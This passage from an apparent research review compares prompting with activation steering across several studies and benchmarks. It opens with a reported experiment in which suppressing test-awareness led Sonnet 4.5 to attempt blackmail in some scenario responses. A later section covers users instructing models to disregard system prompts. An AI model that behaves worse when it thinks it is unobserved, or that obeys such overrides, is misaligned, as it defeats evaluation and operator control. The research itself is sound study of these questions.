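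Evaluators mostly want to know whether the model behaves differently once its suspicion of a test is gone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this on six versions of the blackmail scenario, with 30 responses to each. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the lens directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". The share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses, or 7%. In most of the other responses, the model still refused, but gave ethical reasons instead of calling the scenario a test.

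Nanda objects in his commentary that the edit may only have stopped the model from saying certain words. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so if it can't easily write "this is fictional", its later reasoning will differ even if its suspicion is unchanged. He expects banning those words from the output would also make the model mention tests much less often. He still thinks some of the effect is real, because even the unedited responses that did not mention a test contained no blackmail.

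The researchers compared the edited responses only with unedited ones, not with responses to a more realistic scenario. This makes it hard to treat the 7% as a forecast of real use, where nobody would be removing those directions. Rewriting the scenario until the model stated its suspicion as rarely as it did in the edited responses would give a rate to compare with the 7%.

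## How far a prompt and an activation edit do the same thing

Most of the experiments above don't compare the edit with a rewritten prompt. Premise 4 requires that comparison, and how to interpret the result depends on whether prompts and edits are different kinds of control. A prompt affects the output only through the activations it produces, so any prompt can be described as an edit. It is less clear whether that edit is ever as simple as adding a vector, or whether every edit corresponds to some prompt.

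### The edit that a prompt makes

Heyman and Vandeputte find the edit by subtraction. Let $x$ be a user's question and $x'$ the same question with an added instruction, such as to flatter the user. The model answers $x'$, which gives a reply $y$. They then run the model over this reply twice, once after $x'$ and once after $x$. The words of the reply are the same in both runs, so any difference between the activations at a given token comes from the instruction:

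$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y) - h_i(x, y)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$ of the reply, in whichever layer we are studying. By definition, adding $\Delta_i$ to the activation from the run without the instruction gives exactly the prompted activation, so we can learn how prompts work only by looking at what the $\Delta_i$ are like.

Most steering methods add a constant vector. This reproduces the prompt's effect up to the chosen layer only if the instruction shifts every token along a single direction $z$, so that $\Delta_i = c_i z$, and the shifts have equal size, so that $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert = \lVert \Delta_j \rVert$ for all $i$ and $j$.

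A prompt shifts a model's activations more at some tokens than at others, so the assumption of equal-sized shifts is wrong. Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic and plotted the size of the shift across its replies. The shift was large at some tokens and very small at others. The large shifts tended to come at sentence markers and at points where the reply could either go on to flatter the user or not. They saw similar unevenness for other traits and models.

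Suppose a prompt shifts the activations at four tokens by 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 (invented numbers), a mean of 0.85. An edit that shifts every token by 0.85 is more than eight times too strong on the first and last tokens and about four times too strong on the second. On the third token, where the reply changes direction, it is less than a third as strong as the prompt. Raising the edit to 3.0 would match the prompt on the third token but make the edit 15 to 30 times too strong on the others.

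To repair this, Heyman and Vandeputte compute the strength from each token's own activation:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha \, \max(h_i \cdot w + b,\; 0)\, z$$

Training determines the vectors $w$ and $z$ and the number $b$, and the user can set the overall strength $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $z$ has length one. If $h_i \cdot w + b$ is −0.4, 0.2, 3.0 and −0.1 on the four tokens, the edit shifts their activations by 0, 0.2, 3.0 and 0. The form of the rule comes from attention, with $w$ acting roughly as the instruction's key and the token's activation as the query.

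A prompt steering replacement (PSR) is an activation edit trained to imitate a prompt's effect. One version edits a single layer and another edits all of them. Training either makes the edited activations match the prompted ones or makes the prompted reply more likely. For the persona traits, training used only replies that a judge model found coherent and in which it found that the prompt had worked, so the edit imitates the prompt only where it succeeded. PSR edits usually steer better than constant edits.

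To measure how faithful an edit is to the prompt, they divide its error by the size of the prompt's own shift:

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \Delta_i^{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_i^{\text{edit}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i^{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

A perfect imitation of the prompt has an error of 0, and leaving the activations alone has an error of 1. In the invented example, the constant edit has an error of 0.72 on the third token but 7.5 on the first, so an edit can match the prompt much less closely than no edit does. The average error of single-layer edits to Llama-3.2-3B also rose above 1 in the layer where they acted, then fell below 1 in later layers. The effect of a constant edit made at layer 16 had begun to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern by layer 26. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that later layers partly redistribute the edit to the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

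As a baseline, the researchers also compared the prompt with differently worded instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 on, the all-layer PSR trained to match activations came closer to the prompt's activations than the reworded instructions did. This comparison somewhat favours the PSR, because it was trained to minimise almost exactly this error, while the reworded instructions were not tuned. An all-layer constant edit trained with the same objective also had a low error, so the equal-size assumption seems to cause less error when the edit acts in every layer.

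The same measurements help explain why single-layer edits work best in the middle of a model. Heyman and Vandeputte measured what the instruction adds in each layer by blocking access to it in that layer alone. Layers that added almost nothing past the first few tokens of the question alternated with more active ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the last layer that contributed strongly, or the one right after it, was the layer that Chen and colleagues had found most effective for persona vectors. By that layer, most of the prompt's effect is in place, and a single edit there can add it all at once.

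For several types of formatting instructions, training barely brought the edited activations closer to the prompted ones. One direction per layer probably can't reproduce the effect of those instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte also worked with single instructions, not the long system prompts that deployed chatbots use.

### Where a single direction falls short

A prompt's shift could vary between inputs as well as between the tokens of one reply. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested this on three language models and three models that also take images. They gave each model the same collection of texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activation at the last input token. Then they looked for a single rule that turns the activations under one prompt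 into the activations under the other. The candidates were, in order of flexibility:

- adding one vector
- also rotating and uniformly scaling the whole set
- also stretching each axis separately
- applying any affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector
- applying a small neural network

They scored every rule on inputs it had not been fitted to. Adding one vector explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. But adding the same vector to every activation can't change the distances between them. Two joyful stories about different topics, far apart under the topic prompt, would stay just as far apart. Under the emotion prompt, though, the models grouped stories more by emotion. The affine map was the simplest rule that nearly recovered this grouping.

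Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested the rules causally. They ran the model under the first prompt, replaced one layer's activation at the last input token with its transformed version, and let the model continue. Adding one vector moved the answers considerably closer to the second prompt's task, and each more flexible rule moved them further.

This is evidence against the single-direction assumption, because an affine map generally shifts different inputs in different directions. But the test wasn't clean, because the one-vector rule used the same strength for every input, and the study didn't test a rule with one direction and variable strength, as in PSR. The study also covered only instructions without worked examples, at one token and one layer at a time. Still, a reasonable interpretation is that a constant vector captures the average effect of a prompt but misses much of what the prompt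 does to a particular input.

### Editing only the first few tokens

Prompts and typical edits also differ in when they act. A prompt enters once, at the start, while most edits continue at every generated token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) edited only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then let the model generate the rest without edits. They call this prefix steering.

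They tested short edits on four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The edits were meant to produce refusals of harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, or one of two formats for the final answer to a math problem. A short edit often kept much of the effect of editing throughout, and it reduced accuracy less on unrelated questions or on the math problems themselves. In one example, they edited the activations only at the last prompt token. The model began its reply with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further edits.

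Bao and colleagues trained special vectors for their four-token edits, but Zhu and Zhu used ordinary difference-in-means vectors. They took their activations from the last prompt token, applied the vector at that same token, and chose the layer and strength on separate examples, all of which may have helped.

Attention explains how one edited token could do the work of a prompt. Later tokens can use a prompt token only through its key and value, and editing an existing token changes that token's key and value too. Take one attention head and one later token that draws on the context. Let $a_n$ be the weight it gives to an existing token before normalisation (the exponential of the query-key score), and let $v_n$ be that token's value. Let $a_p$ and $v_p$ be the same quantities for an added prompt token. An edited version of the existing token can stand in for both if its weight and value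 become

$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

Say the existing token has weight 1 and value $(2, 0)$, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value $(0, 4)$. Together they contribute a weight of 4 and a weighted sum of $(2, 12)$. A single token with weight 4 and value $(0.5, 3)$ contributes the same totals.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a vector with this effect exists if some direction changes the query-key score without changing the value. This condition is easy to meet for a single head. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, a value has 64 numbers and an activation has 2,880, so the activation can vary in a large majority of independent directions without changing that head's value.

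An activation edit can match a prompt's effect exactly for one query. The same edit also matches it for any other query that differs from the first only at right angles to one or two particular directions. For the remaining queries, the error grows at most in proportion to how much they differ along those directions. Longer prompts and edits to more tokens add more such directions. Consistent with this, the error measured on OLMo 3 7B tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of edited tokens.

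A stronger edit to fewer tokens can partly replace a weaker edit to more tokens. If a later token attends equally to five earlier ones, shifting one of the five by 0.5 along a vector contributes as much as shifting all five by 0.1, provided the attention weights don't change. Zhu and Zhu tested the general form of this rule by editing a single token at different strengths and comparing the results with an edit of 128 tokens. Of the strengths they tried, the one the rule predicted came closest to matching the longer edit's effect on attention.

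The proof covers one layer and holds everything else fixed. A real edit has to work for all the heads in a layer at once, and there may be no vector that does so exactly. The vectors in the experiments were not derived from the proof, although on OLMo 3 7B they pointed partly in the same direction as vectors fitted to match a prompt's attention output. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they have not shown prompting and steering to be equivalent when a model writes freely.

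They also leave open how the effect lasts. It might persist in the stored keys and values of the edited token, or the model might be continuing the text that the edit made it write. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will probably turn into a refusal regardless of the stored keys and values. The text alone is a less obvious explanation for the mathematics problems, where the edit was meant to control the format of the answer and the model wrote out its reasoning first. One could separate the explanations by recomputing the stored keys and values without the edit after the first few words. If the effect survived, the text would be enough to sustain it.

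### Beliefs and weight updates

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompts and vectors as two ways of changing how strongly a model believes in a latent concept, such as that it is playing a certain character. In Bayesian terms, examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and a steering vector changes its prior probability, the belief held before any evidence. Both then add to the log odds of the concept:

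$$\log \frac{p(c)}{1 - p(c)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is the model's initial leaning. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ measure how much vectors and examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count a bit less than the one before. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the steering strength in earlier formulas.)

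The formula shows how many examples steering can replace. With $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ (again invented), a model without steering needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$. At a steering strength of 2 it needs 4, so the vector replaces 12 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 example answers in the voice of a character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say various statements. They fitted the constants to some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five characters. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the character's answer becomes more likely than not. Near that point, a small change in either the steering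 strength or the number of examples can switch the behaviour abruptly.

These predictions are impressive for so few constants, but they concern the average probability of a one-word answer, and a curve can fit such averages without the model holding anything like a belief. The account covers only concepts that are either present or absent, and only vectors made by contrastive activation addition. The pattern did not hold at large steering strengths, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Within these limits, the study is good evidence that examples and vectors can substitute for each other in their effect on the output.

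Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare a prompt to a change in the model's weights. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of a feed-forward block. Let $u$ be the output of attention at some token without the prompt, and $u_C$ the output with it. The block gives the same result without the prompt if one replaces $W$ by $W + \Delta W$, where

$$\Delta W = \frac{W (u_C - u)\, u^{\top}}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

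For example, suppose $W$ leaves every vector unchanged and the prompt turns $u = (1, 0)$ into $u_C = (1, 2)$. Then $\Delta W$ has rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 2)$, the same result as with the prompt. The update has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, and it is the smallest change to $W$ that gives this result. With residual connections, the formula also includes an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector.

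The full version was checked on a ten-layer transformer trained to do linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the basic result to every token position, later blocks and layer normalisation, and also tested it on simple regression tasks.

The agreement is expected because the equivalence follows from algebra. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, and the model never computes the update. $\Delta W$ contains $u$, which differs from token to token, so in general no fixed weight update reproduces a prompt exactly, just as no constant vector does. Dherin and colleagues did fit one fixed update to a sample of up to 100 queries. As the sample grew, the outputs on new queries approached those of the prompted model, but this was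 a single-layer transformer doing regression, which is much simpler than a chatbot with a system prompt.

### Whether a prompt can reach every edited state

So far, this section has covered how well an activation edit can copy a prompt. According to formal results on the reverse case, it is practically impossible for a prompt to copy an edit exactly.

They build on a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last tokens. "Almost surely" means that identical activations are conceivable but have probability zero, like drawing exactly 0.5 when picking a random real number between 0 and 1.

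Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The first case is impossible because some choice of weights always gives the two prompts different activations. The researchers also show that finitely many steps of gradient descent can't move the weights into the zero-distance set. The theorem assumes random starting weights and exact arithmetic. It can fail if the model uses non-smooth functions, stores its numbers at low precision, or has identical embeddings for two tokens. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activation.

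Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, applied the same reasoning to steering. A model has finitely many possible prompts. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, there are about $10^{53}$ prompts of ten tokens, which is an enormous number but still leaves nearly all of a continuous space of activations empty. Under the same conditions, they prove three results about adding a vector at every token:

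- A random vector almost surely moves the activation to a point that no prompt produces.
- So does a difference-in-means vector, as long as each of the two sets of texts has at least two members.
- If someone deliberately picks a vector that lands on another prompt's activation, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues' experiments on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer add less than the theorems. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations succeeded on ordinary activations but failed on edited ones at the first token. The failure was almost inevitable because nothing precedes the first token, so each vocabulary entry has only one natural activation there. When they took the nearest tokens instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then behaved as if unedited.

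Another experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 worked examples of the edited behaviour before a request. With 32 or more examples, the model often began to behave as the edited model did, yet its activations moved further from the edited ones. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence against Bigelow and colleagues' unified account, because examples and vectors produce similar behaviour through different internal states. But that account predicts only how likely an answer is, so both findings can be right.

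The theorems rule out an exact match but don't establish how close a prompt could come, which Mishra and colleagues name as future work. An exact match is also a very strict standard. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, even two paraphrases of one instruction never produce the same activation, and nobody would call them different kinds of control for that reason.

A prompt can match the output of an activation edit far more easily than it can match the internal state the edit creates. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia. On three models of that period, prompts of at most ten tokens produced the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time. They could also produce any given one of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely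 next tokens the most likely. These results cover single tokens rather than whole replies, so they don't show that prompts can produce any desired behaviour. But they do show that if no prompt can produce a given internal state, that is only weak evidence that no prompt can produce the same output.

The theorems therefore give premise 4 only weak support. Turner and colleagues' argument about eloquent mathematics requires an edit that produces good text no workable prompt would. But an edited state that no prompt can reach might lead to the same text as a prompt, or to nonsense. The theorems do matter for tests that use edits to predict a model's behaviour. As Mishra and colleagues point out, a failure under an edit is not evidence that a user could cause it by typing. The same caution applies to Sonnet 4.5's attempts at blackmail under an edit.

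## Measured comparisons of prompting and activation edits

Premise 4 holds only if an edit gives control that a rewritten prompt doesn't, or gives the same control with fewer resources. The useful evidence comes from running both on the same task and scoring the replies. Such a comparison is more informative when the prompt is carefully written, because an edit can easily beat a careless one-line instruction.

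### AxBench

*AxBench* (January 2025) compares prompting and activation edits on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. It has four subsets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each model. The concepts are labels of SAE features, such as "terms related to apple trees". The model has to follow an everyday instruction unrelated to the concept while working the concept into its response.

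For the prompt baseline, another language model writes a system prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples. These prompts are probably better than most users would bother to write, but nobody tries several versions and keeps the best. Most of the edits are optimized more, with 144 training texts per concept and a search for the best strength.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three:

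$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three is 0, the score is 0. Suppose a reply follows the instruction well and is fluent but only touches on apple trees, so that $c = 1$, $r = 2$ and $f = 2$. Its score is $3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If it leaves out apple trees, $c$ and the score both drop to 0, whereas the ordinary average of 0, 2 and 2 is 1.33. A fluent reply about apple trees that doesn't follow the instruction also gets 0, so an edit gains nothing by forcing the concept in at the expense of the instruction and fluency.

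On the subset for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.075, difference-in-means 0.322 and SAE features 0.191. A reply with no zeros scores at least 1, so at least 68% of the difference-in-means replies and 81% of the SAE replies got a zero for something, which is worse than being slightly less fluent or slightly off topic. SAE features scored lowest even though the concepts are the SAE's own labels. Those labels describe what activates a feature, and features that detect a concept often don't produce it.

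Prompting also scored well below the maximum of 2. Heyman and Vandeputte found that its replies averaged 1.86 for relevance, 1.13 for fluency and 1.06 for the concept. Fluency was between 1.02 and 1.13 for every method they list, so it barely distinguishes them. If the judge rarely gives more than 1 for fluency, the practical maximum is about 1.5 (the score for 2, 2 and 1). Prompted replies seem to lose most of their remaining points because the concept is weak or missing.

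In its second task, *AxBench* has each method score texts for how strongly a concept is present, and measures how well the scores separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Methods that read activations, such as difference-in-means, did best overall, although SAE features were again not competitive. The same difference-in-means vectors therefore detect concepts well but are poor at making the model produce them. The detection result supports premise 1 but not premise 4.

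### Closing the gap

Later editing methods scored considerably higher. RePS, the preference-trained vector, reached 0.892 on the same subset. Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned it carefully, running 72 training configurations for each combination of method and objective. The result also depends on the layer. On the subset for layer 31 of the same model, RePS scored 0.624 and prompting 1.072. On Gemma-2-2B, RePS beat prompting at layer 10 (0.756 to 0.698) but lost at layer 20 (0.606 to 0.731).

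*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the vectors. This network starts as a copy of the model under study with some later layers removed. It takes a description of the concept and the model's activations for the user's instruction, and outputs a vector for that combination. After training on about 16,000 concepts, it scored 1.091 on new instructions for concepts from its training set, against 1.075 for prompting. A version given only the concept description scored 0.751, so fitting the vector to the instruction accounts for much of the gain. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a prompt shifts different inputs in different directions.

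On 500 concepts that the network had not seen, the network scored 0.934 and prompting scored 1.091. This comparison is closer to how people use prompts, since a prompt for a new concept needs no training. Sun and colleagues found that performance on unseen concepts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so training on more than 16,000 concepts may improve it further. The method is arguably only a partial alternative to prompting, because the user still describes the desired property in words and a language model still has to interpret them, though the interpretation reaches the target model as a vector.

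The version of PSR that edits every layer scores highest on the subset, at 1.120. PSR learns to imitate a prompt with a strength that varies by token.

| Method (layer-20 subsets) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
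| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Much of PSR's advantage over RePS comes from editing every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors to match the prompted activations. On Gemma-2-9B, these vectors scored 0.903 when applied to one layer, about the same as single-layer PSR, and 1.053 when applied to all layers. Letting the strength vary by token raised the all-layer score to 1.120.

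The lead over prompting is small on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte report a prompting score of 1.054 in their own breakdown, instead of 1.075. HyperSteer's lead of 0.016 is smaller than the gap between those two scores, so it is practically tied with prompting. PSR's lead is more convincing, at 0.045 or 0.066 depending on which prompting score is used, and it is large on Gemma-2-2B. PSR leads because it includes the concept more often, with a concept score of 1.20 against 1.06 on Gemma-2-9B, though it scores lower on relevance, with 1.74 against 1.86.

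This comparison may favour trained edits, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example replies they are trained on and judges the results. If it gives higher scores to replies that resemble its own, methods trained on those replies benefit and prompting mostly doesn't. Comparable tuning of the prompt, such as choosing the best of ten versions on held-out instructions, might well close a gap of this size.

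### Personality traits at equal coherence

Turning up the strength of an edit can raise its trait score but makes the text worse, so a fair comparison has to hold text quality fixed. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, three traits from the persona-vector work. They adjusted the strength of each edit until its replies matched the prompted ones in average coherence, as rated by a judge model. They then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model answered 20 questions per trait, ten times each.

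| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The plain difference-in-means vector, what most people mean by "steering vector", gets less than half of prompting's trait score on all three models. All-layer PSR matches prompting on the two Llama models and scores 12 points higher on Qwen.

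The scores depend heavily on the required level of coherence. When the edits only had to reach a coherence of 80 out of 100, the difference-in-means scores rose to between 46 and 75, and single-layer PSR reached 83 to 99. If the evaluation had allowed slightly confused text, single-layer PSR would have scored about as high as prompting, or higher.

The prompts came from the persona-vector pipeline, which provides five instructions per trait. They work well on the Llama models, leaving little room for improvement, but less well on Qwen, where a better-worded instruction might have narrowed the gap.

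PSR also learned these traits from the model's own replies to those prompts, so someone first has to find a prompt that works. Avoiding that search was the original argument for editing. The finished edit can still beat the prompt, because it learns only from replies in which the prompt worked.

### Formats, alone and in combination

Format instructions are easier to score, because a program can check whether a reply is in lower case or contains no commas. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, on four models. The prompt baseline includes the instruction in its ordinary wording, while the edited model receives only the task. They fixed the edit strength at 1 instead of tuning it, which if anything disadvantages the edits. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over the 12 types.

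| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no edit | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and single-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

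Each edit does worse than the prompt on three of the four models. Trying every edit and picking the best one for each model would beat the prompt on two, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The prompt beats the edits most clearly on Gemma-2-9B, the strongest model.

The edits trail partly because five of the 12 types need a detail that varies from case to case, such as how many sections to write. An edit trained for "several sections" can't specify that this user wants three. Without those five types, all-layer PSR beats prompting on three of the four models. On Phi-3-mini, for example, it scores 79% against 68%, and its replies are slightly more coherent. On Gemma-2-9B it still loses, by 78% to 85%, and its coherence is 11 points lower. Handling such details is still a real advantage of prompts, because people can put any number into a sentence but would need a separate or more complicated edit for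 each.

The most useful result in the table is that combining a prompt with an activation edit works better than the prompt alone. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points and reduced coherence by amounts ranging from almost nothing on Gemma-2-9B to 6 points on Mistral-7B. On its own, a constant vector in one layer left Phi-3-mini at 11.6%, no better than doing nothing, but adding it to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.9%. On the other three models, adding such vectors to the prompt raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points. These gains would be expected if the effects of prompts and vectors add up, as Bigelow and colleagues propose.

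The baseline here is the plain instruction, so the results show that an edit improves on an ordinary prompt, but not that it improves on the best one available. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, or adding one example of a correct reply, would take little effort and might work as well as the edit.

### Broad traits and exact words

These results disagree partly because the benchmarks require different things of the model. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of target at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to express autonomy at the broadest level, express it by presenting decisions as its own choice at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the most specific. They built eight targets per level in each of three domains (personality, sentiment and features of language), and ran Gemma-2-9B,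 Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 30 test questions per target.

A judge model scored concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. One prompt baseline only describes the target. The other adds three pairs of good and bad answers from the data that the edits trained on, which makes it the better-matched comparison. Averaged over the three models and three domains, the scores are:

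| Method | What to express | How to express it | Which words to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

For broad traits, both edits work about as well as a prompt without examples, with RePS marginally ahead, but a prompt with three examples does better than either. On broad personality targets, Gemma-2-9B expressed the trait more strongly with RePS than with the prompt with examples (3.15 against 2.71) but followed the question less well (3.10 against 3.87). PSR showed the same tradeoff on *AxBench*.

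Difference-in-means does almost nothing when the target is an exact word. This may be because, for 21 of the 24 combinations of personality target and model at this level, Xu and colleagues' search settled on the weakest strength listed, which practically switched the edit off. Stronger edits presumably damaged the text without producing the right word. A constant vector acts at every token, but the word has to appear only once or twice, in a suitable place. An instruction lets the model choose that place. PSR might do better here because its strength varies, but the study didn't include PSR, HyperSteer or edits to more than one layer.

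Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why prompting did so well on *AxBench*, whose concepts come from SAE features and are often narrow. That seems plausible. It would also mean that the benchmark understates how well edits work for people who want a cheerful or formal tone and don't care about particular words.

### Control against quality in summaries

The benchmarks above combine control and quality into one score or hold one of them fixed. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured the two separately on summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, they built difference-in-means vectors, usually from 100 contrasting pairs, and tried strengths from −5 to 5. They scored each property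 with classifiers and word-based measures, and quality by how predictable and repetitive the text was and how closely it matched a reference summary.

The prompt baseline is weak because it only adds one phrase, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints", to a request for a summary and gives no examples. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarized news articles, that phrase raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. The vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. For readability, the prompt did as well as the vector at making the text simpler and better at making it more complex.

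So the vector can produce a larger shift in sentiment, but it can also degrade the text. Quality fell substantially on all models at strengths above 2, and on some at lower strengths, while prompting had a negligible effect. Braun and colleagues describe two stages. First the model invents facts that fit the target, such as good news that the article doesn't contain, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with the target. The first stage is more worrying for a summary because a sentiment classifier counts invented good news as positive, so some of the jump to 0.79 may come from it.

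The comparison is also uneven because only the vector has an adjustable strength. A prompt could have asked for an extremely positive summary, but the study doesn't report how much more positive the result would have been. Adjusting the vector is still convenient because it allows small, repeatable steps, which are hard to get by rewording a prompt.

Combining the vector with the prompt again gave the best results. With Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction took a strength of roughly 1.5 with the vector alone and 0.5 with the combination. Quality holds up well at the lower strength, but at higher strengths the combination amplifies the damage as well as the effect. When a Qwen 3 model was steered towards a topic, the combination hurt the summaries more than the vector alone did once the strength passed 1.

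Braun and colleagues also tried a conditional edit on Gemma 3 4B that skipped tokens whose activation was already further towards the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control, so the same trade-off remained.

### Where a prompt meets resistance

The best case for premise 4 would be a property that a prompt can't produce because something in the model or the conversation works against it. One candidate is an instruction that the user tries to cancel. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS vectors in reverse, to keep a concept out of the reply, and compared them with a system prompt that forbids it. When the user's message merely invited the concept, prompting won on every model, with 1.45 against 1.10 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, for example. (The scoring is the same as before except that the absence of the concept earns the points.)

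Then they had the user's message tell the model to disregard the system prompt. For this test they used 20 rules that a program can check, like those in IFEval.

| Model | System prompt before the user's message | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.774 | 0.808 (layer 10), 0.557 (layer 20) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.952 (layer 20), 0.518 (layer 31) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

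Putting the system prompt after the user's message made it even less effective. The vector has a big lead on the two larger models because a user can tell the model to ignore the system prompt but not an addition to its activations. On the smaller models, the vector leads at only one of the two layers.

This is evidence for premise 4, with two reservations. First, the attacks targeted the prompt, and nobody tried to write a message that would defeat the vector. Second, the prompt failed because the model gave the user's later words priority over the earlier rule, and models trained to rank system prompts above user messages may resist better. The result was closer when the user instead supplied a long series of examples that break the rule. Against that attack on Gemma-3-12B, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message, and much better than one placed before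 it. However, when the system prompt comes after the user's message, the model tends to reveal it in its replies.

A second candidate is behaviour that safety training suppresses, since a model may refuse a request for it. In the summarisation study, neither the prompt nor the vector worked well alone. Asking the 1-billion-parameter Llama model for "toxic and harmful language" raised its average toxicity score from 0.00 to 0.01. The vector raised it to 0.10 at strength 2, but mostly by reducing the text to strings of toxic words. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, moderate strengths produced a clear increase only when combined with the prompt.

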